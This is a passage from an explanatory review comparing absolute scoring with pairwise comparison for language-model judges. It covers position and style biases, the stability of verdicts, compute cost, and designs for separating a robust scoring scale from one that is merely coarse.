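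Two other sets avoid this problem because every pair has a winner and the researchers used probability-weighted scores, which seldom tie. RewardBench-Chat contains 358 ordinary pairs. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. One instruction, for instance, asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The right answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the misleading one lists nine uses of the technology. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

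| Judge | Ordinary, scores | Ordinary, comparison | Misleading, scores | Misleading, comparison | Misleading, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Every judge did better when comparing two answers on the ordinary pairs and when scoring each answer separately on the misleading ones. The scoring method was the same for both sets, so the kind of answer most likely explains the reversal. Scoring's advantage on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to two for GPT-4o, a difference of only six pairs for GPT-4o that could easily be chance.

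GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36.1%, which is worse than guessing, so it often chose wrong answers for their superficial appeal. The researchers read 100 of its wrong verdicts and its reasoning for each, and in 64 it had correctly described the weaker answer's flaws.

PREPAIR, in which the judge analyzes each answer alone before comparing them, helped the weaker judges most. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both analyses in response to a single prompt containing both answers, its accuracy rose only to 37.6%. This supports the researchers' explanation that seeing the answers together causes many of the judges' errors.

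Jeong and colleagues report that PREPAIR improved accuracy by an average of 24.48% relative to each judge's starting accuracy, or about 11 percentage points, across six judges. On MT-Bench, however, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 were about three points less accurate with PREPAIR than with ordinary comparison. An evaluator would therefore have little reason to use it with a strong judge on ordinary answers.

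### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues tested how style affects each protocol, using Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B as judges. They first recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. They then had o3-mini rewrite the other answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip.

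| Added feature | Flips with scores | Flips with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordiness | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Individual judges averaged from 8.8% to 10.2% with scores and from 32.3% to 38.0% with comparisons. The larger judges were not consistently more resistant.

Some of these flips may not be mistakes. Models such as LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B wrote many of the original answers, and a rewrite by o3-mini could make them clearer as well as more assertive. The experiment did not include a neutral rewrite to measure this effect. Tripathi and colleagues stress that they measured changes from each judge's original preference, not accuracy.

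Ties may also have lowered the flip rate for scores. A tied pair has no less-preferred answer to rewrite, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers handled ties. If 60% of pairs tied at first and all of them counted as unflipped, the 9% flip rate would rise to 22.5% among pairs that first received different scores.

A second test used 400 prompts with formatting rules that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to consider only these rules. When two answers followed all the rules and one had an added style, the scores tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases and the comparisons in 2.4% to 7.3%. A tie was the correct verdict, so the comparisons were usually wrong. But the high tie rate for scores is weak evidence of robustness, because both answers deserved a 7, the top score, and a judge that favored the style could not have scored it higher.

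The researchers also gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs in which one answer broke one, two or three rules. Scoring and comparison both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate if it broke one or two rules, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed. This is their best evidence for scoring, because the judges had to detect a real difference as well as ignore the style. But breaking a whole rule is a fairly large fault, so the test doesn't show how well scoring works for subtler ones.

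Finally, the researchers ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo rating, a system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, those models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and less in the one based on scores. The ranking based on scores was more stable, but it may have been wrong. The paper names GPT-4 among the three lowest models under scoring, while in the original MT-Bench results GPT-4 had a higher win rate than GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B in all eight categories.

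### Winners without a clear gap in the scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) raised a different objection to comparison. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10, all at a temperature of 1.

The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. But when comparing the two answers directly, GPT-4o-mini favored one of them in most of its comparisons on each of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 26. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. For each judge, this share exceeded 20% on eight questions.

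Yagubyan concludes that comparison exaggerates very small differences. The significance test doesn't establish this, because it pools all the questions. If one model's answers were better on half the questions and worse on the other half, the overall difference could be zero even though every pair had a clear winner.

The spread of the repeated scores allows a rough check. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. If both answers to a question deserved the same score, the average size of the gap between two means of 50 scores would be about

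$$0.60\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{50}}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.10$$

The observed gaps were about two and four times as large, so the scores probably did separate the answers on some questions. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for their scores to differ.

Setting the average of 50 scores against a single comparison is also unfair. Suppose one answer's true mean is 0.36 points higher, and scores for each answer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.60 points. Scoring each answer once would put the better one ahead only about 66% of the time. With a gap of 0.19 points, that falls to 59%. Single scores could therefore change the winner more often than these comparisons did.

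Some verdicts may have changed because Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between runs. The paper uses the label "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, so its counts can't separate a preference for the first answer from a preference for that model. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that random sampling caused most of them.

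Even so, one comparison is a poor basis for choosing between two good answers. Averaged over the questions, it took a majority vote over 11 comparisons to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. On the less stable questions, the probability was only 90% even with 15 comparisons.

### Robust scores or a coarse scale

A low flip rate can mean that the judge ignores style, or only that its scale is too coarse to show the effect.

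Suppose a confident tone raises a judge model's unrounded score for an answer by 0.3 points, and the model then reports the nearest whole number. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, the tone changes 30% of the reported scores. When the same model compares two equally good answers, the confident one wins every time. Comparison therefore looks far more vulnerable to tone, although tone shifts the unrounded score by the same amount under both protocols. A factual correction that raises the unrounded score by 0.3 points would also change only 30% of the reported scores, and the corrected answer would win every comparison.

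An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making two edited versions of each answer. One would add only style, such as a confident opening to the bread answer, and the other would add a small real improvement, such as naming carbon dioxide. The judge would assess each version against the original under both protocols, with a tie counting as half a win. The invented results below show how to interpret the test.

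| Protocol | Improved version wins | Styled version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 85% | 52% |
| Too coarse | 54% | 52% |
| Easily distracted | 90% | 80% |

A test with only the styled version couldn't distinguish the robust protocol from the coarse one. The original answers should be of middling quality, so that their scores can rise, and experts should confirm that the style edit leaves the quality unchanged. The experimenter should also have the judge compare the improved version directly with the styled one, because a judge swayed by style would choose wrongly there.

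Differences in tie rates also need correcting. The experimenter could break ties with probability-weighted scores, or count the comparisons where the judge's preference is weakest as ties until both protocols tie equally often. If scoring were still less affected by style and detected as many improvements as comparison did, a coarse scale couldn't explain its advantage.

None of the experiments above makes both edits to the same answers, but some come close. Jeong and colleagues' misleading pairs are good evidence that scoring can be more robust than comparing, because the weighted scores rarely tied and the better answer had to get the higher score. Tripathi and colleagues' rule-breaking answers support the same conclusion. But Landesberg found that GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had scored equally, so tied scores alone are poor evidence of robustness.

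### The cost of judging *n* answers

Scoring *n* answers takes *n* calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls, or *n*(*n* − 1) with each pair judged in both orders.

| Answers | Scores | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

Using several judges multiplies these figures. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which every judge makes all *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons, so three judges would need 29,700 calls for 100 answers.

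Comparing two answers in only one order is risky when they are close in quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had three language models judge pairs of similar answers from the same model, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.

A fair test of scoring against comparing should give both methods the same amount of compute. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both orders takes 90 calls, enough to score each answer nine times. Each comparison also uses more tokens than a score because the prompt contains two answers. In a small test by Landesberg, six comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens as four scores with GPT-4.1-mini, and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5.

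That test asked the judge to pick the best of four answers and measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieved:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{Q_{\text{judge}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}}-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *Q* is the average quality of the chosen answers. Recovery is 0% for random choices and 100% for a judge that always finds the best answer.

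| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with four scores | Recovery with all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Scoring was cheaper and did better with both judges, but these samples are small. In the main benchmark of 5,000 prompts, recovery of GPT-5's scores was only 21.0%, so the small test probably differs from the benchmark in more than size. On 3,741 of those prompts, using the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, though almost none had comparisons for all six pairs. Evaluators who need to pick the best of several answers should test both scoring and comparison on that task.

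Comparing only some of the pairs saves money. Liusie and colleagues found that judging half as many pairs, but in both orders, lowered the Spearman correlation by only about 0.01. They also suggest sorting algorithms, which use earlier verdicts to decide which pairs to compare next. Merge sort, for example, needs at most 573 comparisons for 100 answers.

Sorting assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Besides the conflicts between scores and comparisons, Wang and colleagues found that judges sometimes break this rule. When Tripathi and colleagues tested two older judges on sets of three answers, Llama 3 8B broke it in 10.8% of samples and Llama 3 70B in 7.6%. If every pair is compared, a few such errors may have little effect on the ranking, but in a sort, one wrong verdict can put an answer far from its correct place.

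### Uses that need an absolute level

Comparing answers is enough to choose the best of several drafts or to rank models at one point in time. But win rates depend on the other answers in the set, so they can't show whether an essay passes or whether a company's assistant is getting worse from month to month.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modeling as uses that require calibrated absolute judgments. A student who wants to know whether a proof earns three marks out of five gets little help from learning that it is better than a classmate's. Reward modeling trains a model to predict how good an answer is, usually so that developers can use its predictions to train another model. Its need for absolute judgments is less clear, because developers also build reward models from comparisons.

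Comparison can still help decide which essays pass if the evaluator supplies the standard. Suppose examiners agree on five essays that only just deserve to pass. The judge could compare each new essay with all five, in both orders, and pass it if it wins more often than it loses. For 100 new essays, that takes 1,000 calls, about a tenth of the number needed to compare every pair in both orders. Using several borderline essays reduces the influence of any one writer's style, but a polished essay with weak content could still beat all five. Examiners would need to include polished but weak essays when they check the judge's pass decisions against their own.
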